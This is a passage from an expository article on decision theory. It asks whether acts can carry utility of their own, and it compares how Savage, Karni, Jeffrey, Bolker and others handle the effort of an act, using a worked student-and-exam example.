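# Do agents have utilities for actions or only for world states?

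## What does it mean to say that an act has a utility?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on them, in most examples a person. In the standard version, expected utility theory, the agent gives each option a number that combines how good its possible results are with how likely they are, and takes the option with the highest number. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and designers of artificial agents all use some form of this idea, but they disagree about where the number comes from. On one common view, only the ways the world might turn out have value in their own right, and an act's value derives from theirs. But people also seem to care about what they do. They dislike telling a lie even when nothing comes of it, and they mind the effort of a job even when the job succeeds.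 Whether expected utility theory can include such values depends a good deal on how one defines its basic terms.

### Acts, states and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who is about to go on a long walk and wonders whether to bring an umbrella. Taking it and leaving it are the *acts*, the things the agent can do at will. Rain and no rain are the *states*, the conditions that the agent does not control and that help determine what each act leads to. An act and a state together yield an *outcome*, and here there are three: dry but encumbered, wet, and dry with free hands.

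The *probability* of a state is the agent's degree of belief in it, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. The *utility* of an outcome measures how much the agent wants it. Suppose rain has a probability of 0.6, and the walker assigns a utility of 0 to getting wet, 5 to staying dry but encumbered, and 10 to staying dry with free hands. Leaving the umbrella then has an *expected utility* of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is the average of the two possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Taking it gives 5 in any weather, so the walker should take it. The word "expected" is slightly misleading, because a walker who leaves the umbrella gets either 0 or 10, never 4.

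Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses "utility" to cover anything that motivates an agent, including bodily cravings, moral commitments and the wish to be a certain kind of person. This is broader than the word's older meaning, pleasure, and broader than selfish advantage, which many people still take it to mean. In this broad sense, an agent's utilities can include concern for its own conduct.

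Most textbooks nonetheless attach utility to outcomes alone. In the umbrella entry, outcomes are what the agent wants for their own sake, and acts are what it wants for the sake of something else. The artificial intelligence textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* likewise takes as a basic assumption that utilities of outcomes express an agent's preferences. But in the outcome "dry but encumbered", being encumbered is part of carrying an umbrella, not a later result of it. Similarly, in Bradley's (2014) *Decision Theory*, which considers a choice between walking and taking the bus, every outcome of taking the bus includes "pay for a ticket". Both tables count a drawback of the act itself as part of the outcome.

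### A student and an exam

A student is deciding whether to study. Passing is worth 10 and the effort of studying costs 1. The chance of passing is 0.8 with study and 0.3 without. That gives four outcomes:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | −1 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 |

Studying comes out worse by 1 in either column, but it raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.8. Studying is therefore worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7, and not studying is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. A student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* forgets that studying changes the chance of passing. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail, so he had better not study.

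The trouble with the table is that passing is not a state in the proper sense, because the student has some control over it. Schwarz leaves the repair as an exercise for the reader. One solution is to sort the possibilities by how the result would respond to studying. If nobody ever fails *because* of studying, the two chances split into three states:

| | Would pass either way (0.3) | Would pass only by studying (0.5) | Would fail either way (0.2) | Expected utility |
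|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | 9 | −1 | 7 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The averages are the same as before, but the bad argument has gone, since there is now a column in which studying wins.

Studying has an expected utility 4 higher than not studying, because the extra 0.5 chance of a pass adds 5 and the effort subtracts 1. The effort subtracts that 1 whether the student passes or fails, and would do so even if the university cancelled the exam the next morning. Calling the −1 a value of the act itself means that it belongs to the studying and not to anything that follows from it.

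A utility function that covered only "pass" and "fail" could not account for the effort of studying. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma reports the philosopher James Joyce's rule that a description of an outcome is incomplete if it omits any circumstance that would make the agent like the outcome more or less. "Pass" is incomplete by that rule, because the student prefers an easy pass to a laborious one. The complete outcomes are "study and pass", "study and fail" and so on, and each includes the act.

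In this example, the effort of studying lowers utility by the same amount whether the student passes or fails, but it need not. Schwarz later gives the student different utilities: 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying and −2 for failing without studying. Here studying lowers utility by 4 if the student passes and by 6 if the student fails. The student still cares about studying as such, but we can't assign it a single utility without knowing the exam result.

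Utility has no natural unit or zero, so decision theorists usually fix the scale with gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of an agent choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If the agent finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The student's numbers work the same way. If an effortless fail is 0 and an effortless pass is 10, then the 9 for a pass after studying means that the student finds that outcome exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.9 chance of an effortless pass and a 0.1 chance of an effortless fail. Doubling all four numbers, or adding 100 to each, would change no choice. The difference of 1 that studying makes is therefore a comparison between two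 outcomes that differ only in whether the student studied, and its size is a tenth of the distance between failing and passing.

Some people find this way of measuring utility backwards. The *Decision Theory FAQ*, posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that this method defines utility through preferences over risky acts, while many would rather start from preferences over outcomes or states of the world. That is a fair complaint about definitions, but it doesn't settle what the agent values. We can measure how much someone wants a pass by watching them gamble for it, without supposing that they care about the gambling.

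### Three meanings of "the utility of an act"

One person might say that studying has a utility of 7 for this student, and another that it has a utility of −1. Both would be right, because they are talking about different things.

The 7 is a *derived* value. The student calculates it from what studying may lead to, so it depends on the student's beliefs. If the student came to think that studying left the chance of passing at 0.3, the same calculation would give 2, and not studying, at 3, would be the better choice. Schwarz compares such cases to wanting a hammer to hang a picture, a desire that goes away once one learns that the picture needs only glue. A person can also get a derived value wrong. The encyclopedia's entry on causal decision theory distinguishes "utility" from "expected utility" because someone may mistakenly value a bet more highly than its expected utility warrants.

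The −1 is the *intrinsic* value of the act, meaning how good or bad it is to do the act, apart from anything it leads to. It doesn't change when the student's beliefs about the exam change. The 7 already includes the −1, so the two numbers don't conflict.

A third meaning comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Such a program may keep a *stored* number for each action that summarises how the action has turned out so far. Suppose the student has studied for ten earlier exams and passed eight of them. The average result is (8 × 9 + 2 × (−1)) / 10, which is again 7. The student could keep this record without knowing why studying helps. If the student learned that the next exam would be marked at random, the derived value would drop at once, but the stored average would stay at 7 until new results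 lowered it. Nobody could recover the −1 for effort from the stored number alone, because that number combines the effort with the exam results.

### Two kinds of state, and worlds

"State" is ambiguous too. For the decision theorist, a state is a circumstance outside the agent's control, such as whether this is an exam the student would pass only by studying. In reinforcement learning, a state is the condition of the agent's surroundings at one time step, such as nine in the evening with four chapters unread and an exam tomorrow. This report calls that a *momentary state*. An hour of studying changes the momentary state to one with three chapters unread, but it must not change the decision theorist's state, or the table goes wrong in the way the student's first table did. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) added a third use when he suggested in *The Foundations of Statistics* that one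 might call consequences "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world".

A *world* is different from both. It is a complete way things could be, from beginning to end, so it includes what the agent does. In every world, the student either studies or doesn't. This is why many philosophers treat an act as a proposition, meaning a set of worlds. "The student studies" is the set of all worlds where the student studies. Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, quotes David Lewis's definition of an agent's options, which divides worlds by how the agent acts into the narrowest propositions the agent can make true at will. Schwarz thinks the definition fails as it stands, because anyone who can raise a hand at will can also make it true at will that they raise a hand *and* Caesar crossed the Rubicon, which is a narrower proposition. This objection concerns how finely to divide options and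 doesn't affect the point that worlds already differ in what the agent does.

So the claim that an agent has utilities "only for world states" can mean different things. If a world state is a whole world, the agent can still dislike studying, because it can rank worlds in which it studies lower. If a world state is the state of things at one moment, such as the day exam results come out, the effort of studying affects the agent's utility only if it has left some trace by then.

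### What the evidential and the causal theorist say

People who agree on all these terms can still disagree about derived value. *Supposition and Choice* describes two camps that start from the same values for worlds but disagree about what it means to suppose that the agent does the act.

In evidential decision theory, an act's value is the average value of the worlds in which the agent does it, weighted by each world's probability given that the agent does it. In effect, the act is as valuable as the news that the agent will do it.

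In causal decision theory, an act's utility is the average value of what would happen if the agent did it. Good things that the act indicates but does not help cause do not add to its utility.

If studying raises the chance of passing, evidential and causal theorists both assign 7 to studying and 3 to not studying. But suppose that studying has no effect on passing, and that the chances are 0.8 and 0.3 only because conscientious students tend to study and would pass anyway. An evidential theorist who knows nothing more about the student still gets 7 and 3. A causal theorist puts studying exactly 1 below not studying, because its only effect on utility is the effort it takes.

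Saying that an act has a utility raises several questions. Savage kept acts, states and outcomes strictly apart, so it is unclear whether an outcome in his theory can include the act itself. Richard Jeffrey put acts and everything else on a single scale of desirability, which raises the question of whether valuing an act still differs from valuing a world. If an act's value is the value of what it brings about, we need to know whether that includes performing the act, and what to compare the result with. If an agent may care about any feature of its own acts, any behaviour might count as rational, which would make the requirement of rationality empty. Finally, an agent that has to learn what its acts do must decide what to store and find out whether its records show what its acts cause or only what they are a sign of.

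## Where does Savage's theory put the value of an act?

In Savage's theory, all the value is in the consequences. An act's only utility is its expected utility, which depends on what the act would lead to in each state. An agent who cares about the act itself has to include the act in the description of its consequences. The theory allows this, but the agent then has to compare acts that nobody could perform.

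### Acts as functions

Savage started with a set of states and a set of consequences (his word for outcomes). He treated an act as a *function* from states to consequences, meaning a rule that assigns exactly one consequence to each state. If P(s) is the probability of state s, f(s) is the consequence of act f in that state, and u(f(s)) is the utility of that consequence, the expected utility of the act is

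U(f) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × u(f(s)).

Savage began with an agent's preferences among acts. He proved that if these preferences obey certain postulates, they determine both the probabilities and the utilities (Gaifman and Liu 2017, *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*). The agent then always prefers the act with the higher U.

In Savage's best-known example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten:

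| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

The second act means washing a saucer in either state. Savage's theory had no other place for this nuisance, so he listed it among the consequences.

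Because an act in Savage's theory is a function from states to consequences, two acts with the same consequence in every state are the same act. Suppose a friend will ignore whatever we tell her. If the consequences cover only what happens to the friend, then lying to her and telling her the truth are one act, and nobody could prefer one to the other. Someone who dislikes lying has to add "having lied" to the consequences.

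### States that the act cannot change

The formula uses the same P for every act, so an act must not alter the probabilities of the states. The student's first table broke this rule by using "pass" and "fail" as states. In Bradley's causal version of Savage's requirement, the act must not affect which state obtains. A state also cannot include the act itself. Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, point out that a state determines the consequence only once we fix an act.

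If studying never makes anyone fail, three states are enough for the exam. There is also a general recipe, due to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, which Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, describes. We take every way of assigning a result to each act and count each one as a state. Two acts and two results give four states. Suppose one student in ten would pass only without studying, perhaps because studying late leaves them too tired to think:

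| | Would pass either way (0.2) | Only if studying (0.6) | Only if not studying (0.1) | Neither way (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | 9 | −1 | −1 | 7 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |

Studying leads to a pass in the first two columns, whose probabilities total 0.8. Not studying leads to a pass in the first and third, whose probabilities total 0.3. These are the same chances as before, so the expected utilities are also the same. They would stay the same if the third column had any probability from 0 to 0.2, as long as the other columns were adjusted to keep the totals at 0.8 and 0.3. So the student needs an opinion about how often studying backfires, even though that opinion doesn't affect the choice.

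Spohn disliked this recipe. Its states consist of claims about what would happen if the agent did one thing or another, and he thought decision theorists should avoid such claims unless they had no alternative. The number of states also grows quickly, since five acts with two possible results each need 32. He preferred another model of Fishburn's, which drops the separate states and gives each act its own probabilities for the consequences. The student would assign 0.8 to passing after studying and 0.3 to passing without it. That is closer to how most people would think about an exam, but Spohn admitted that deriving so many probabilities from preferences alone looked hopeless.

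### Putting the effort into the consequence

To account for the effort of studying, the student needs four consequences, each with its own utility: "pass after studying", "fail after studying", "pass without studying" and "fail without studying". This creates a difficulty because Savage determines which of two consequences an agent prefers by comparing two *constant acts*, which yield the same consequence in every state. He therefore needs a constant act for every consequence. Gaifman and Liu note in *Context-dependent Utilities* that his proof depends on this assumption, although he never listed it among his postulates.

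The constant act for "pass after studying" has that consequence in every state, including the one where the student would fail either way. Studying leads to failure in that state, so the constant act can't be studying. It must be an act of not studying whose consequence includes having studied and passed. Savage's theory requires the student to rank this act alongside the real options.

There are many more such acts, because Savage also lets the agent combine acts, following one in some states and another in the rest. From the four constant acts, the student can build every assignment of the four consequences to the four states. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 acts, and the student can perform only two of them.

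Savage's own examples have the same problem. The constant act for "six-egg omelet" produces a good omelet even when one of the six eggs is rotten. In another of his examples, a woman going on a picnic must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket without knowing whether there will be anywhere to swim. The constant act for "a refreshing swim with friends" gives her the swim even when she has bought the racket and there is nowhere to swim.

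According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some philosophers, including Joyce, consider such nonsensical acts the main problem with Savage's result. Joyce's own rule that outcomes must be complete makes the problem worse, because constant acts become stranger as outcomes include more of what the student cares about. A bare "pass" could occur in many states, but "pass after studying" can occur only where studying would work.

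Gaifman and Liu grant that the cook can imagine a miraculous omelet, but they think it is too much to ask the cook to weigh the miracle against everyday possibilities and give it a utility. They also consider replacing each consequence with a sum of money that the cook values equally, since the cook could receive money in any state. They reject this because much of the appeal of Savage's theory was that it could evaluate things other than money and goods.

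### Making do with two constant acts

Gaifman and Liu solve this by keeping just two constant acts, one better than the other, and using them as the ends of a measuring scale. Suppose these are "fail without studying", at 0, and "pass without studying", at 10. Both are easy to imagine, since a university could cancel the exam and fail or pass everyone.

To measure the utility of "pass after studying", we start with the states in which studying leads to a pass, which have a probability of 0.8. We form an act that yields "pass after studying" in those states and "fail without studying" in the others. We then look for a subset of the 0.8-probability states such that the student would be equally happy with this act and one that yields "pass without studying" in the subset and "fail without studying" everywhere else. If the subset has a probability of 0.72, the utility of "pass after studying"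 is 0.72/0.8 = 0.9 of the way up the scale, or 9. The student never has to imagine passing through study in a state where studying fails.

The method assigns utilities only to *feasible* consequences, those that some act yields with more than zero probability, and it covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences. Gaifman and Liu think these limits are worth accepting, since real decisions involve a finite number of options and results. Savage had considered a similar restriction. He observed that we could round the length of a human life to the nearest microsecond and get finitely many possibilities, but he worried that the same reasoning would rule out infinite sets in all of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu answer that Savage's theory is meant as a philosophical foundation for probability, so mathematical convenience should count for less.

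With the repair, each consequence is possible in the state where it occurs. The student still has to consider the odd act of studying exactly when studying would work, which would require knowing in advance whether it would. The repair also leaves value where Savage put it, in consequences, so the effort of studying counts only as part of a consequence.

### A separate term for the act

Economists often handle effort more directly. In a *principal-agent* model, an employer or insurer (the principal) deals with someone whose effort it cannot observe (the agent). The agent's effort changes the probabilities of the results, and the agent's utility is the utility of the result minus the disutility of the effort.

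Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, derives a formula of this kind from preferences. His agent chooses an action *a* together with a bet *b*, which pays different amounts of money depending on the "effect", such as falling ill or staying healthy. The action might be a diet, and the bet a health insurance policy. Leaving out any new information the agent receives before choosing, the value of the pair is

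the sum, over all effects θ, of π(θ | a) × u(b(θ), θ), plus v(a).

Here π(θ | a) is the probability of the effect given the action, and u is the utility of receiving the payment b(θ) when that effect occurs. The last term, v(a), depends only on the action, so Karni adds it once, outside the sum. If we set the money aside and give passing a utility of 10, failing 0 and studying a v of −1, studying is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. Not studying has a v of 0 and is worth 3. These are the same totals as in Savage's theory, but "pass" can now mean just passing, whether or not the student studied.

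Karni also has a way to separate v(a) from the rest. Suppose the student's parents promise a consolation payment that makes failing exactly as good as passing. It then no longer matters how studying affects the result, so if the student still prefers not to study, the reason must be the effort. Karni calls such an arrangement a *constant utility bet*. His proof requires that enough of these bets exist, which is itself a substantial assumption, but they don't require anyone to pass by studying in a state where studying fails.

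Another reason he avoids Savage's constant acts is that Savage assumes a consequence has the same utility in every state, and observing choices cannot test this. Suppose an agent's choices fit a probability of 1/2 for each of two states. The same choices also fit probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 if every consequence is worth a third as much in the first state as in the second. Either way, the two states carry equal weight in the agent's decisions.

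Karni's formula is narrower than Savage's in one respect. Its separate term for the act works well when effort is equally unpleasant whatever happens, but not when effort feels worse if it was wasted. For Schwarz's student, studying lowers utility by 4 after a pass and by 6 after a fail, and no single v(study) can equal both −4 and −6. Savage's theory can represent this student by giving each of the four full consequences its own utility.

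Economists speak of *moral hazard* when people can influence the events they are betting on or insured against. Karni's work is often grouped with that of the economist Jacques Drèze, who studied the same problem earlier, but Drèze's actions carry no cost of their own. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, stresses this difference and makes the same assumption as Drèze. In Baccelli's version, the value of a bet is the highest expected utility the agent can reach by choosing among the available probabilities:

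v(f) = the maximum, over all available probabilities π, of the expected utility of f under π.

The v in this formula is the value of a bet, not of an action. The action matters only because it makes certain probabilities available.

Suppose passing is worth just 1 to the student, and failing 0. On Drèze's approach, the student studies, because studying is worth 0.8 and not studying 0.3. Karni's formula subtracts 1 for the effort of studying, so studying is worth 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and not studying is still worth 0.3. The student therefore does not study, and would do so under this formula only if passing were worth more than 2.

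Baccelli deliberately leaves out how much someone dislikes each action. He assumes that an observer sees only the person's bets, and it is hard to work out from bets alone both which hidden actions someone can take and how much they dislike each one. Karni assumes that the actions are observable.

### Utilities without probabilities

The psychologists Duncan Luce and David Krantz tried to let acts influence events by changing Savage's functions. They reasoned that someone who takes a plane can't have a car crash on the way, so flying should have no consequence in the states where the car crashes. In their theory, an act is a function defined only on some of the states, and its expected utility is an average over those states. For the student, studying would be defined only on states in which the student studies, and its expected utility would again be 7.

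Spohn objected that the states compatible with an act are exactly those in which the agent does it, so their total probability is the probability of the act. He thought a decision theory should not include probabilities for acts. Even an unconditional probability of passing can imply one. If the student gives passing a probability of 0.6 overall, 0.8 with study and 0.3 without, then the probability of studying must be (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.6.

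Spohn argued that the student shouldn't have a probability for studying, first because it plays no part in the choice. The student compares 7 with 3, however likely either act is. He also argued that bets can't reveal such a probability. If the student is offered enough money for having studied, the student will take the bet and study, however unlikely that seemed beforehand. This shows that betting is a poor way to measure beliefs about one's own acts, but not that people have no such beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Isaac Levi on Spohn's side, and on the other side Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that such probabilities make sense and that deliberation often needs them.

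Spohn found a different advance in Luce and Krantz's theory, which can assign utilities to combinations of a state and a consequence. The same consequence may therefore be worth more in one state than in another. But the theory still gives an act no value of its own.

Spohn had no objection to acts having intrinsic utilities, and he was surprised that almost nobody had worried about them. He noted that to include them in Fishburn's model, one would have to represent the act twice, as an act and as part of its consequences. The only theory he knew that could handle them directly was Jeffrey's, which also gives acts probabilities. He wanted to remove those probabilities and keep the utilities.

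## How does Jeffrey value acts and world states on one scale?

Jeffrey's theory, set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), has both the utilities that Spohn wanted to keep and the probabilities that he wanted to remove. Savage had needed states, consequences and functions from states to consequences, but Jeffrey used only propositions. "The student studies", "the student passes" and "it will rain tomorrow" are all propositions. An act differs from other propositions only in that the agent can make it true at will. Since acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, one function can give a value to each of them. Jeffrey called this value *desirability*, written here as V.

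### Averaging over worlds

A proposition is true in some worlds and false in others. Its desirability is the average value of the worlds where it is true, weighted by how likely each of them is if the proposition is true:

V(X) = the sum, over all worlds W where X is true, of P(W | X) × V(W).

Here P(W | X) is the *conditional probability* of W given X, which is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of X. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) suggest thinking of V as a utility function on worlds that we extend to every proposition we can form from those worlds.

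The student cares only about studying and passing, so we can lump together all the worlds that agree on those two things. Suppose there is an even chance that the student will study:

| | Probability | V |
|---|---|---|
| Study and pass | 0.40 | 9 |
| Study and fail | 0.10 | −1 |
| Don't study, but pass | 0.15 | 10 |
| Don't study, and fail | 0.35 | 0 |

The chances of passing are still 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 with study and 0.15/0.50 = 0.3 without, so V(study) is again 7 and V(don't study) is 3. The formula also covers things that the student can't simply decide to do, such as passing or failing. V(pass) is (0.40 × 9 + 0.15 × 10)/0.55, or about 9.27. It is below 10 because a student who passes has probably studied. V(fail) is about −0.22.

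For two propositions A and B that can't both be true, the formula yields an averaging rule:

V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The value of "A or B" therefore never falls outside the range between the values of A and B. Schwarz points out in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that this value rises if the agent prefers A to B and learns that A is the more likely of the two.

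The student will certainly either study or not, so the averaging rule gives this proposition a value of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5. The student will also certainly either pass or fail, and averaging over those outcomes gives the same value, 0.55 × 9.27 + 0.45 × (−0.22) = 5. The value is the same however we divide up the possibilities. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this *partition invariance* and thinks any reasonable theory of choice must have it, because people rarely describe their decisions in all the detail they care about.

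Savage's formula lacks this property. If we wrongly use "pass" and "fail" as Savage's states, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 for both acts, studying is worth 4.5 and not studying 5.5. The student who thought studying was wasted effort made this mistake. Jeffrey's formula gives 7 for studying and 3 for not studying from the same table, because it uses the chance of passing *given* each act.

### Value as news

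On Joyce's reading of the theory, to prefer X to Y is to prefer learning that X is true to learning that Y is true. Something certain is no news, so we can measure how good a piece of news is by subtracting the value of the certain proposition from the value of the news. For the student, the certain proposition has value 5. Learning that they study is good news worth 7 − 5 = 2, and learning that they don't is bad news by the same amount. Learning that they pass is good news worth about 4.27.

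Jeffrey's chapter *Decision* gives the example of preferring a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one, even though nobody can affect the weather. A person can also rank the sunny day against an act, such as studying, because the ranking concerns what one would like to be true, whether or not one can do anything about it.

How good a piece of news is depends on what one already expects. Suppose the student becomes 90% likely to study, and the chances of passing given each act stay the same. V(study) is still 7, but the certain proposition is now worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.6, so the news that the student will study is worth only 7 − 6.6 = 0.4.

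Desirabilities can also behave in ways that ordinary talk of preference hides. Jeffrey imagines someone who prefers death to dishonour and intends to act on it. It would seem to follow that this person prefers not being dishonoured to staying alive, but it doesn't:

| | Probability | V |
|---|---|---|
| Dead and dishonoured | 0.33 | 0 |
| Dead, not dishonoured | 0.33 | 1 |
| Alive but dishonoured | 0.01 | −100 |
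| Alive, not dishonoured | 0.33 | 10 |

Death has a V of 0.5 and dishonour −2.9, so death is better. Yet staying alive has a V of 6.8, higher than the 5.5 for not being dishonoured. Staying alive is such good news because, if this person is alive, their honour is almost certainly intact.

Causal theorists object that V rates an act higher for good things that the act indicates but doesn't cause, as in Newcomb's problem. In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) accepts that this may count against V as a guide to choice. But he thinks V still correctly measures how good it would be if the agent did the act, and that this is worth knowing even when it doesn't settle what to do.

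### Why the effort needs no term of its own

Every world in which the student studies already includes the effort of studying, so Jeffrey doesn't need the separate term that Karni used to subtract it. Subtracting another 1 at the end would count the effort twice.

Jeffrey treats acts that people mind for moral reasons the same way. He considers someone who could try to gain $1,000 by work or by theft, either of which might fail. If only the money mattered, the two successes would be equally good. Someone who prefers honest work can put "gain $1,000 by working" and "gain $1,000 by stealing" in separate worlds and value them differently. The wrongness of theft lowers the value of worlds where the theft fails as well as those where it succeeds, so it lowers V(steal).

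An act also doesn't have to lower utility by the same amount in every case. Schwarz's student minded studying more after a failure. With studying, the student's utilities were 1 for passing and −8 for failing; without it, they were 5 and −2. With our usual chances of passing, V(study) is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−8) = −0.8 and V(don't study) is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) = 0.1, so this student should skip studying, by a small margin.

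Jeffrey's theory also avoids Savage's impossible acts. "The student studies and passes" is a proposition with a probability of 0.40, and nobody has to imagine it happening in a state where studying would fail. Propositions keep their actual probabilities when the agent combines them, which Jeffrey considered the theory's main advantage.

V(study) doesn't show how much of the value of studying comes from the act itself, though. Comparing "study and pass" with "don't study, but pass" isolates the effort only because the student cares only about the effort and passing. If studying also led to a sleepless night, the value of "study and pass" would reflect the tiredness too, and the difference would no longer measure the effort alone.

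### What preferences determine

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions ranks propositions as if by Jeffrey's formula. The agent's ranking must cover all propositions except the impossible one, and it must be complete, free of cycles and continuous. It must also satisfy two axioms that Broome explains.

The *averaging* axiom applies to propositions that can't both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, it must rank "A or B" strictly between them, and if it is indifferent between A and B, it must rank "A or B" equal to both.

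The purpose of the *impartiality* axiom is harder to see. It relies on a test of whether two equally good propositions are also equally probable. Suppose A and B each have a value of 4, C has a value of 10, and no two of them can be true together. If each has a probability of 0.1, then "A or C" and "B or C" are both worth 7. If B instead has a probability of 0.3, "B or C" is worth only 5.5, because B has more weight in the average. An agent who is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C" must therefore consider A and B equally probable. The axiom requires the test to give the same answer whatever we use for C, as long as C is better or worse than A and B. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that one can explain the axiom only by assuming the theory it is meant to support, but he notes that one of Savage's postulates has the same fault.

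From these conditions, Bolker derived a probability P and a second quantity N, which can be negative. Both are additive, so if A and B can't both be true, N(A or B) = N(A) + N(B), and the same holds for P. The desirability of a proposition X is N divided by P, or V(X) = N(X)/P(X). For the student's studying, N is 3.5 and P is 0.5, so its desirability is again 7.

However, P and V are not the only pair that fits the agent's preferences. If we shift the scale so that the certain proposition is at 0, another pair that fits equally well is

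P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + cV(X)) and V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + cV(X)),

where c is any number that keeps 1 + cV(X) above zero for every proposition, by a margin. For the student, shifting the scale means subtracting 5 from each value. With c = 0.1, we get:

| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study and pass | 0.40 | 4 | 0.56 | 2.86 |
| Study and fail | 0.10 | −6 | 0.04 | −15 |
| Don't study, but pass | 0.15 | 5 | 0.225 | 3.33 |
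| Don't study, and fail | 0.35 | −5 | 0.175 | −10 |
| Study | 0.50 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Don't study | 0.50 | −2 | 0.40 | −2.5 |

The student ranks propositions in the same order in both versions. But on the new figures, the student is 60% likely to study, and the chance of passing if they study is 0.56/0.60, or about 0.93, instead of 0.8. Someone who knew only the student's ranking couldn't tell which figures were right.

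These preferences don't determine the disutility of the effort either. In the original version, studying lowers the value of a result by 1 whether the student passes or fails. In the new one, it lowers the value of a pass by about 0.48 and that of a fail by 5. The effort has disutility in both versions, but we can't tell from these preferences whether it is the same for a pass as for a fail. We can in Savage's theory, because it also uses preferences among impossible acts.

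The exception is an agent whose desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, for whom P is unique and V is unique apart from its zero and unit. Joyce doubts that anyone should have such preferences. He doesn't consider the lack of uniqueness in other cases a serious defect, because rival theories remove it only by assuming an implausibly rich set of options. He would rather place separate conditions on the agent's beliefs, pointing out that a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely.

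### Doing without worlds

Bolker's theorem also assumes that the agent can always divide a proposition into more specific ones. Broome illustrates this with Savage's example of a refreshing swim. The swimmer might get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp might drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely the agent thinks these outcomes are. The value of "swimming and getting cramp" also depends on the agent's beliefs, as does the value of any more specific proposition.

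The theorem therefore needs no smallest worlds. Summing over worlds is a convenient way to work out the student's numbers, but Bolker's version has only propositions, and the agent averages over finer and finer ones without ever reaching a finest. Broome thinks a theory shouldn't take complete worlds for granted, though he doesn't rule out that they could serve as outcomes with a value of their own.

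The AI researcher Abram Demski builds on this in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), which opposes a view he calls "reductive utility". On that view, an agent's utility is a function of worlds, which are complete physical descriptions of the universe, and a computer could calculate that function to any desired precision. Demski would rather start with the events an agent can think about. Quarks are then no more basic than tables and chairs, and an agent can value a table without knowing what it is made of. Its values for events only need to be consistent with one another, as the averaging rule requires.

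His main example is a button that the agent may press on any day. Pressing it at some point is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. No program could calculate this utility by inspecting the world day by day, because it would run forever if the button was never pressed. An agent can still have expectations without evaluating an infinite history. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to first pressing it on day one, 1/8 to first pressing it on day two, and so on. The value of its situation is 0 at the start. After one day without a press, the probability of never pressing rises to 2/3 and the value falls to about −3.3. After two days without a press, the probability is 0.8 and the value is −6.

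In a critical review published with the post, the reviewer accepts that defining utility on physical worlds is a problem, since the agent's understanding of physics may change. But the reviewer thinks Demski has only hinted at a solution, because he doesn't specify what language the propositions are in or how an agent should revise its values as it learns. The reviewer also mentions a rival approach that deals with changing physics and keeps the utility function.

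The reviewer also gives a counterexample to the claim about computation. Suppose that a computer program is chosen at random, and the button is pressed on day n if and only if the program stops after n steps. A computer can calculate the chance that the button is pressed by any given day. But it can't calculate to arbitrary precision the chance that the button is ever pressed, because that is the chance that a random program ever stops. So an agent that values events may face the same difficulty as one that values worlds.

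Demski later wrote that he had conflated three separate points, and that the insights were mostly Jeffrey's. The point about computation is the weakest, but his case for valuing events directly doesn't depend on it. That case also applies to acts, because an act is an event. An agent can give "I press the button" a value without first giving values to complete worlds, but that value must equal the average value of the more specific ways of pressing the button. An event can also concern the whole of history, as "the button is never pressed" does, so valuing events isn't the same as valuing momentary states.

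### Can the student predict the studying?

We had to assume an even chance of studying to get the value of 5. Spohn thought agents should have no such probabilities for their own acts. Levi agrees, and argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that an agent can't both treat an act as up for decision and use a probability of doing it to decide what to do.

His argument uses bets. Suppose someone offers the student a bet that costs 0.9 and pays 1 if the student studies, both in units of utility. There are now four options:

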